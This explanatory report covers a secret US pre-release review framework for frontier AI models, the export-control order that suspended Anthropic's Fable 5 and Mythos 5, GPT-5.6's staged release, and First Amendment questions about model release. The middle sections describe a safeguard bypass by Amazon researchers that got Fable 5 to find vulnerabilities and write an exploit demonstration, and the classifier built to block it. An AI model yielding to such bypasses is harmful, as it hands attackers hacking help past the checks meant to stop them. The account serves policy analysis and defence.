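A Semafor columnist made a better case for secrecy, arguing that the framework's real purpose was to give the government a head start on new capabilities. Some of these would be useful for attacking foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and a government would want to keep that knowledge private. A presidential memorandum issued three days after the order fits his interpretation. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national-security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to the agencies'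 own staff.

There are also practical reasons to hide some details. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. Foreign intelligence services could learn which abilities worry the NSA most, and a list of trusted partners would show them which organisations had access to unreleased models. But these reasons don't justify hiding ordinary procedure, such as how long a review lasts, who decides, and how a company can object. The US government, for example, publishes its criteria for security clearances but keeps individual files private.

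The Semafor columnist acknowledged that nobody would accept secret tests for drugs or cars. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute pointed out that if both the framework and the evaluations are secret, the public can't judge whether the benchmarks are any good. In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. One of their arguments, Stan reported, was that secrecy favours the largest companies.

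In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to Britain, whose AI Security Institute received an early version of Mythos Preview to test. If the American government has a say in who gets a model early, it may be able to exclude even a close ally's testers. When Axios asked about foreign access in August, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

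### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit watchdog, has tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records but exempts several kinds. The group's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), dated August 7, asked for the complete text within 20 business days. On September 1 the group sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. Its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the federal court in Washington to make those agencies process the request faster.

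In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) also argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress. He added that the public should not assume the administration was acting in good faith, because it had already retaliated against AI companies. Section 3 gives officials no power to choose which companies may release a model, so Allen's claim about companies described what he thought was happening rather than what the order allows. His claim about customers turned out to have more support.

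The science office released the first records within two weeks, 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. They revealed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had been involved in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

On September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four subjects: the framework itself, the documents naming trusted partners, the legal authority for the system, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse through which the government and companies are meant to coordinate fixes for software flaws. The two sides had reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration still declined to produce the key documents.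 On October 30, it withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages.

The government did have to list what it was withholding, and the list is informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes three kinds of record:

| Record | Date | Length | Reasons given for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, privileged deliberations |
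| Draft of the executive order, with discussion of legal authority | May 24 | 7 pages | Privileged deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying cleared trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 pages | National security, the same law, confidential business information |

The messages are the best public evidence of how the government helps to choose partners. Officials told companies which partners they had "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The names came from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office, so it seems that companies proposed customers and the government approved them. This practice began at least five weeks before the framework was finished. The first message is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6. The list doesn't show which companies received the messages or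 whether officials rejected anyone. No legal ban stops a company from giving customers early access without clearance, but if it chooses to wait, those customers can use the model early only if an official agrees.

Protect Democracy asked what law allowed the government to run the system. The only record the government identified was a draft of the order itself, written three days after Trump cancelled the first signing. Other legal advice may exist that the search did not cover or find. The government listed no records on the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

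The national-security claim is also hard to reconcile with the White House's earlier statements. That exemption protects only properly classified information, but in August the official defended keeping the framework private while implying that it was unclassified. The government may have classified some or all of it later, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. In its letter to Protect Democracy, the government warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". A judge who doubts such a claim can read the document in private before ruling. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6, when the framework was still secret.

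## What happened when the government held back a model?

Before the August framework, the Trump administration held back American AI models three times. In April it opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to more organisations. On June 12 it used export law to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers first. Only the block was a legal order, and it is doubtful that export law allowed it. The order still affected the request to OpenAI, which came while a competitor's best models were offline.

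### Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to let the military use its products for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge temporarily blocked both actions on March 27, as Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* recounts. Mythos Preview gave the two sides a reason to talk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House on April 17, when the administration wanted more access to the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

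Anthropic also wanted to add about 70 companies to the roughly 50 organisations that already had the model. On April 29, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the plan. Officials cited security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. They feared the model's hacking ability would get into the wrong hands. They also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve both more companies and the government, according to the newsletter Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and said it was discussing the additional recipients with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

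The security reason serves the public interest, although the companies left out could have been using the model to fix their own security flaws. The capacity reason mostly protected the government's priority access to the model. Both reasons became public through anonymous officials and press reports, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

No law gave the White House a veto over who received the model. Transformer noted that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the objection, though this would have worsened its relations with a government that had already blacklisted it once. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". His phrase described the practical effect better than the legal position, since nobody had told Anthropic that going ahead would be illegal. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim thought that private companies should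 not make such decisions alone, but he objected that officials had no thresholds for intervening and were making up the rules as they went.

The officials' objection at most delayed the expansion. By the summer, Anthropic had announced about 150 more participants, twice as many as officials had opposed adding.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic, the American government, Britain's AISI and several private firms had helped it test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and none of them had found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking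 abilities.

Researchers at Amazon then reported a narrower bypass. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had little to gain from a false alarm. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

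Amodei then spent a day in tense calls with officials, including the National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and Lutnick. The administration says it tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. According to Bracy, a senior White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. In its public statements of June 12 and June 30, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that it had refused.

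Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. From then on, the company needed a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States, or to any foreign person inside it. It faced financial penalties for not complying, Axios reported.

Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the ban also covered people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's own staff. An American company's account could also have foreign users. Legion LegalTech, a legal-software company in San Jose, has Canadian developers who work from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic had no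 grace period in which to build a nationality check, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

### Was the order justified?

Officials gave several reasons for the order, and not all of them called for the same remedy. One was the bypass, which Anthropic could try to fix. Another was the fear that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models for cyberattacks, according to Reuters' account of the letter, cited in Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not have resolved a third concern by changing Fable 5. An administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks.

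Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. It later tested eight other models, and all eight could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. They included some of its own older models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling every model with a flaw of this kind would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers.

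The argument is strong if the standard was that one narrow bypass justifies a recall, because no developer can yet prevent all such bypasses. But officials never published a standard, and they may have used a different one. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so a bypass could matter more than the same bypass in a weaker product, even if the first one found exposed only harmless material. The dispute therefore depends on whether the Amazon finding was a sign of worse bypasses to come. Anthropic said it was not, because its safeguards deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and the Amazon researchers had only bypassed the blocks on harmless requests.

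Independent opinion mostly favoured Anthropic on the facts. Bracy reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order, writing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". The government's own testers at CAISI may have partly agreed. Anthropic says they examined both the original and repaired safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

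Yet when a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, who had assessed the danger, he pointed to CAISI. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, reports that Ball had written in June that CAISI was under a stop-work order for most of the dispute. Without the assessment we can only guess, but these accounts could all be true if CAISI made its assessment early and thought the safeguards were strong but the model was too dangerous to rely on them.

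Some observers suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The later request to OpenAI weakens the theory that officials were interested only in Anthropic. They may still have treated Anthropic more harshly, since it received an order and OpenAI received a request, but the officials say they made a request to Anthropic first.

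### How the models came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the first weekend. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that there were now "appropriate safeguards" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). The list had more than 100 names, all of them American (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

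The version with fewer safeguards returned first, even though the reported bypass concerned the version with more. This sequence makes sense if officials trusted their selection of users more than the model's refusals. The first return also left out foreign partners, including AISI, which was evaluating the models when the government's order cut off its access.

To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI program that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. On June 30, Commerce lifted the remaining controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the order.

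In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future releases, according to 9to5Mac's account of Lutnick's June 30 letter. In its own, longer list, Anthropic offered officials expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a significant amount of computing power for government research. Some of this continued existing work under the company's testing agreement, but the commitments extended to future models, while the dispute had begun over two existing ones. Even after the licence requirement ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners would get Mythos 5.

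Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for judging bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposed scoring each bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could learn the technique. If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. A shared scale would have given the two sides something more specific to argue about on June 12 than whether a bypass existed.

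### GPT-5.6

A source told Axios that OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, since before the order against Anthropic (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). On June 24, Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick. Altman told employees the same day that it would go first to a small group of partners because the government had asked for this, according to The Information. Quartz (2026) reported that the request came from the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, and that about 20 partners were to get the model. The preview began on June 26.

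Accounts differ on how much choice OpenAI had. The company described the limited release as voluntary and said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. In a memo to staff, Altman wrote that the government was approving access customer by customer. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cited a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. Records later revealed by Protect Democracy's lawsuit support the view that OpenAI had less choice than it said, since they show that officials sent their first message naming "cleared" partners on June 25.

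Nobody had reported a bypass this time, and OpenAI did not consider the model dangerous enough to hold back. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model had found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not built a complete working exploit by itself. It therefore fell below "Critical", a danger threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI agreed to the delay because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks. It also acknowledged that such thresholds can't cover every way people might use a model.

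CAISI did further testing while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and OpenAI announced the launch late that night. GPT-5.6 became generally available on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

A White House official denied that the government had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, pointing out that the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. Kahn (2026) had already written in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that the government was essentially running a licensing regime while denying it.

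The official was right about the text of the order, but Kessler partly supported Kahn's view later in July. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked him whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order, according to S&P Global. He said this after GPT-5.6 was out, so it isn't evidence of a threat to OpenAI. But it does mean that Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, regarded them as the backstop for a voluntary system. Ball's description therefore fits GPT-5.6 better than it fitted Mythos Preview in April, when officials had not yet used a legal power of this kind on a model.

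The request to OpenAI also divided Trump's supporters in the technology industry. Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, he later warned that restricting access to the best American models would abandon Trump's strategy for winning the AI race: "We deviate from that strategy at our peril."

### The law behind the June order

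Commerce regulates exports of dual-use goods mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which Kessler runs, applies the law through regulations. The bureau usually controls a product by adding it to a published list, often after inviting public comment.

In an is-informed letter, the bureau privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence, effective immediately. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers that might be involved in weapons programmes. The letters often come before a wider public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. They also need less agreement within the government than ordinary licensing decisions. The State, Defense and Energy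 departments review licence applications, but Kessler testified that they did not have to sign off on the letter to Anthropic.

Commerce had sent such letters before, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. This letter also covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies, whereas a typical chip letter concerns a few suspicious buyers. Ball called the move "baffling" from an administration that was loosening controls on advanced chips for China, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

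The letter's breadth became harder to explain when Bloomberg published the text on June 16. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied it to everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that Commerce did not identify the military-intelligence uses it feared. Commerce also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision fits a new AI model better but leaves open whether Anthropic was exporting anything.

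When someone abroad uses Fable 5, the model stays on a server and only the prompt and the answer cross the border. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considered what Commerce might be treating as the export. The weights are the best legal fit because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them, so controlling them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees. The export could also be the model's answers, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop other controlled items, which might include instructions for building certain hacking tools. But Commerce had restricted the models as a whole rather than particular kinds of answer.

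The government's case is weakest on access itself. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it. For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as sending it to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users see neither the weights nor the source code, and Commerce has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. It has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

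Commerce would probably point to distillation, in which a competitor asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. If distillation can copy much of a model's ability, giving someone access begins to look like transferring the technology. Anthropic would have trouble dismissing this danger, because it has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of doing this through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. With a lot of work, programmers can reconstruct something like a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. If the possibility of slow reconstruction doesn't make sharing a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model one.

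Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible, but he was writing the day before the letter became public. The Harvard essay, written after its text was available, called the basis "novel and uncertain", and its closer reading of the regulations is more convincing. The administration had also given up a firmer basis in May 2025, when Trump's Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule that had put the weights of advanced models on the control list.

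### What a court could do

Legion LegalTech, the company with Canadian developers, sued the government in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

That was a sensible approach, because the Act exempts Commerce's export decisions from the general law on court review of federal agencies. Judges normally ask whether an agency had good reasons and explained them. In an export case, a challenger must instead show that Commerce went beyond what Congress allowed or violated the Constitution, including its protection of free speech. A court could therefore rule on whether using Fable 5 counts as an export, but it would be unlikely to decide whether the Amazon bypass was dangerous enough to justify the order.

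The government can also end a case by withdrawing the restriction. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which gave it grounds to argue that the case was moot, meaning that nothing remained for the court to decide. The D.C. Circuit (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed an appeal as moot and erased the lower court's judgment after the State Department stopped refusing a company's applications to export defence goods. The government made the same argument in a long dispute over files for 3D-printed guns, after it had moved the files out of the export rules at issue (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, 2023). A plaintiff can answer that officials are free to reimpose the restriction, and Kessler's remark about his bureau's tools would help Legion argue this.

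Anthropic had the most direct grievance but did not join the suit. The company said it was grateful for the administration's "ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. It had already sued the same administration over the Pentagon's supply-chain label. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the label, and at a hearing on July 30 she called the government's position "really troubling", according to Fortune (2026). Judges are therefore willing to question a national-security claim against an AI company, at least under the different laws that apply to that case. But the supply-chain dispute was still in court in August, whereas negotiation brought Fable 5 back in nineteen days. A company losing customers every day has good reason to negotiate, even if it thinks it would win in court.

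## Is releasing an AI model a form of speech?

No court has decided whether the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", covers the release of an AI model. A single answer may not be possible, because a release can involve four things: the model's outputs, the developer's choices in shaping it, the publication of its weights, and paid access to it on a server. The claim to protection is strongest for written answers that people read, and weakest for the weights and for commands that a model sends straight to another machine.

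When a company challenges a restriction on free-speech grounds, judges first ask whether the activity counts as speech, a question lawyers call coverage. If it does, they ask whether the government's reasons are good enough to justify the restriction. Much of the public argument is about coverage, but a court can agree that releasing a model is speech and still uphold the restriction.

### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

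A restriction is content-based if it targets speech because of what the speech communicates. Judges then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the restriction serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* notes that few laws survive this test.

If the government's reason for a rule has nothing to do with the message, judges apply intermediate scrutiny. The government must then have a substantial interest, and the rule must not burden much more speech than necessary, though it doesn't have to be the least restrictive one available.

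A version of intermediate scrutiny comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The government can restrict a partly expressive act if it has the constitutional power to regulate the matter, the rule furthers an important interest, that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression, and the rule burdens expression no more than the interest requires. O'Brien lost because the government needed men to keep their cards so that it could run the draft, regardless of their views on the war.

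### The code cases

In the 1990s, exporting strong encryption software from the United States generally required a licence, and posting it on the internet could count as exporting it. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle, which he described in an academic paper, a computer program and plain English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish any of them, but exempted the paper after he sued.

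A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable text of a program, to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel therefore held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint on scientific expression, and that they were unlawful because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion.

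Fletcher wrote that much software surely isn't expressive, though people often cite the case for the idea that all code is speech. She also left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. Snuffle was easy to treat as an idea because it couldn't encrypt anything until somebody added a component that Bernstein had left out. The ruling isn't binding, because Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew it four months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never happened because the case became moot.

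Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) went further than Fletcher and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Judges would consider what the code can do only when weighing the government's reasons, under intermediate scrutiny. Commerce had since amended its rules, so the Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether national security justified them.

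In 1999 Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program called DeCSS that unlocked the encryption on DVDs so people could copy the films. Eight film studios sued him under a federal law against distributing such tools, and he replied that he was a journalist showing readers his evidence. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech, including object code, because experienced programmers can read it. But it upheld the order to take the program down. The judges reasoned that a program can do its work at the click of a mouse, unlike a recipe, which does nothing until a cook understands it and decides to act. They treated the law as content-neutral because it was aimed at the unlocking, not at anything DeCSS might teach a programmer.

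*Corley* is closer to a dispute about a model with hacking ability than either encryption case is. DeCSS, the program at issue, was a tool for defeating security, and the court accepted that people would misuse it once it was released.

A more recent ruling makes it harder to show that the First Amendment covers code at all. The company Defense Distributed sued over a New Jersey law against giving unlicensed residents files that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) held for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Anyone claiming protection has to show what the code communicates, to whom and for what purpose, and the company's complaint had not done so. Krause added that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware don't automatically infringe coders'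 freedom of expression. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) still described the ruling as a partial gain for technology companies, because the court accepted that the First Amendment can cover some code.

### Outputs

A model has no constitutional rights, so the argument for protecting its answers depends on the rights of its developers and users. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, by Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, gives some weight to the developer's rights and probably more to the user's. Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026) supports the argument from users' rights with a long line of Supreme Court cases. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), for example, the Court struck down a rule that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Chinese publisher's rights didn't matter,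 because the American reader had a right to receive the magazine. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court refused to hold a bookseller criminally responsible for the contents of every book in his shop, since he would then stock fewer books and the public would have less to read. Barthold argues that pressure on an AI company restricts its users in the same way.

The leading argument on the other side is that nobody is speaking. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, points out that developers build these systems to say almost anything, including things they have never thought of or would reject. Users don't supply the message either, since they are asking for an answer they don't already have. According to a survey of these arguments in Lawfare, Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy reach a similar conclusion because no human knows the content of a model's output at the moment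 the model generates it.

Salib accepts that Americans have an interest in listening to a speaker without rights, but thinks the government needs only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason to override it. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Supreme Court let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak.

The disagreement about outputs therefore depends largely on whether they are more like the magazine in *Lamont* or the visitor in *Kleindienst*. *Lamont* fits better because the post office impeded a reader's access to the text itself, as an official who blocks a model would. *Kleindienst* was about who may enter the country, a matter on which judges give the government unusual latitude. Salib concedes that immigration may explain part of the result. Barthold calls *Kleindienst* "a wash" and leaves it off his list of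 favourable cases.

One trial judge has considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the company after her teenage son killed himself following conversations with its chatbot. The company said the First Amendment barred the suit and compared its chatbots to characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Judge Anne Conway answered that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the AI behind a chatbot). She declined to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", as *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, emphasised. Courthouse News wrongly reported that she had found such models not to be speech.

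Conway also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, MTSU reported. Under that approach, Anthropic could have invoked its customers' rights if it had gone to court in June. But *Garcia* is weak authority. The free-speech group FIRE calls its First Amendment analysis "cursory", and the case later settled.

None of this treats hacking outputs separately, and they vary a great deal. A model that explains to a software maintainer why a line of code is unsafe gives information to a person. A model working as an agent may send machines on someone else's network thousands of commands that no one reads, and the Second Circuit has said that a programmer's communication with a computer is never protected. A written exploit falls somewhere between, because a researcher can study it to understand the flaw, but an attacker can also run it without understanding it.

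### The developer's choices

Developers decide what a model learns from, how it talks and what it refuses to do. Barthold treats these choices as editorial decisions and relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. The Supreme Court said that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be expressive, as a newspaper editor's choices are, though it sent both cases back to the lower courts. An essay in Lawfare likens training an AI model to setting a newspaper's editorial direction.

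Unlike a newspaper editor, an AI developer can't review each output before it goes out. Salib compares the later stages of training to teaching an unruly child good values, because the developer gives general guidance but doesn't choose the sentences. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also wondered whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to an AI. Barthold thinks that requiring a human choice behind each output is legally wrong and unworkable.

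The comparison with editing fits some of a developer's choices better than others. If officials told a developer to make its model friendlier to the president, they would be interfering with the kind of decision that *Moody* protects. A filter that stops a model from writing ransomware expresses very little, so a company ordered to strengthen one would have trouble showing that the order suppressed any message.

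Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, took roughly this position at a panel in a House office building on September 22. According to the NetCaucus (2026) transcript, she said that some of what developers do is expressive and "a lot" of it is not, and that the difficulty will be telling which is which. Still, she thought the largest First Amendment danger was probably officials' wish to control what people learn from AI.

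Barthold spoke for NetChoice, the technology trade association that had brought *Moody*. He called a model a tool for speech, like a video camera, and ranked the listener's rights first, the right to use such a tool second, and the companies' own rights deliberately third. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, largely agreed. She said users' and developers' rights reinforce each other but stressed that First Amendment rights have never been absolute. She expected the hard arguments to be about which restrictions are allowed and who is liable when a chatbot's information leads to harm.

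The three panelists were talking mainly about chatbots. Barthold said things get "quite complicated" with agents, and Ruane left open what the First Amendment means for an AI that acts in the world, such as one that buys the wrong airline ticket. Governments worry about cyber-capable models most when the models work as agents, so the panel's broad agreement has limited bearing on this dispute.

### Weights

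Published weights fit the code cases poorly, partly because no person wrote them. In *Corley*, the judges protected object code because they had evidence that programmers read it, but nobody reads weights that way. Researchers are trying to work out what the numbers mean, though in 2024 Salib described their progress as slow and limited. If they succeed, this part of the argument against protection will weaken.

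Judge T.G. Nelson's dissent in *Bernstein* also applies better to weights than it did to Snuffle. He objected that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it rather than discuss it. The same is surely true of most people who download a model.

But scientists do publish weights to communicate with other scientists. Fletcher valued source code partly because other cryptographers could turn it into a working program and test the author's claims. Researchers who have a model's weights can likewise run the model and test its developer's claims. Publication can also make a political point. Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to show that the export rules were absurd, because they controlled encryption but not the publicly available mathematical functions anyone could use to build it.

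Under Krause's approach, whether releasing a model's weights counts as speech could depend on who publishes them and why. A university laboratory that released them with a paper, for other researchers to examine, would have a better claim to free-speech protection than a company releasing the same file as a product. This is awkward for security, because the file is equally dangerous in both cases. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections.

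### Paid access

Customers of a closed model never receive its weights. They send questions and get answers, and a ban on access stops both. A developer could therefore have a free-speech claim against such a ban even if it lost the argument that weights are speech. Salib himself suggests that outputs can be treated as tools for producing speech, and under that theory judges would apply intermediate scrutiny. So he and Barthold disagree mostly about how demanding the test for a ban on access should be.

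The nearest precedent is *Vartuli*, an earlier Second Circuit case that the judges discussed in *Corley*. The defendants sold a program that signaled when to buy and sell currency futures. When the government said they had to register as trading advisers, they objected that the program's advice was speech. They lost because they had told customers to obey the program mechanically, "with no second-guessing". The court acknowledged that the signals might well have been speech for a customer who treated them as advice to think over.

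Applied to AI, this reasoning would distinguish customers by how they use the model. Someone who asks Fable 5 about a flaw and considers the answer is like the customer who thinks the advice over, while someone who sets an agent to work on a network unsupervised is closer to the trader who obeys every signal. But a developer sells both uses through the same service, so an order that cuts off the service would stop both.

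The June order complicated the question because it barred only foreign nationals. Salib notes that foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights. Fletcher, however, thought the government could not even argue that cutting an American off from a foreign audience raises no First Amendment concern. If providing the model is Anthropic's own expression, the order burdened an American speaker. In practice, it also cut American customers off from the model's output.

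### Would a rule about hacking ability survive?

If a law delayed the release of any model that scored above a set level on hacking tests, the government would argue that it was regulating what the model does, as in *Corley*. The tests would support this argument, because in AISI's simulated networks a model succeeds if it takes over the machines, and nobody has to judge the ideas in its output.

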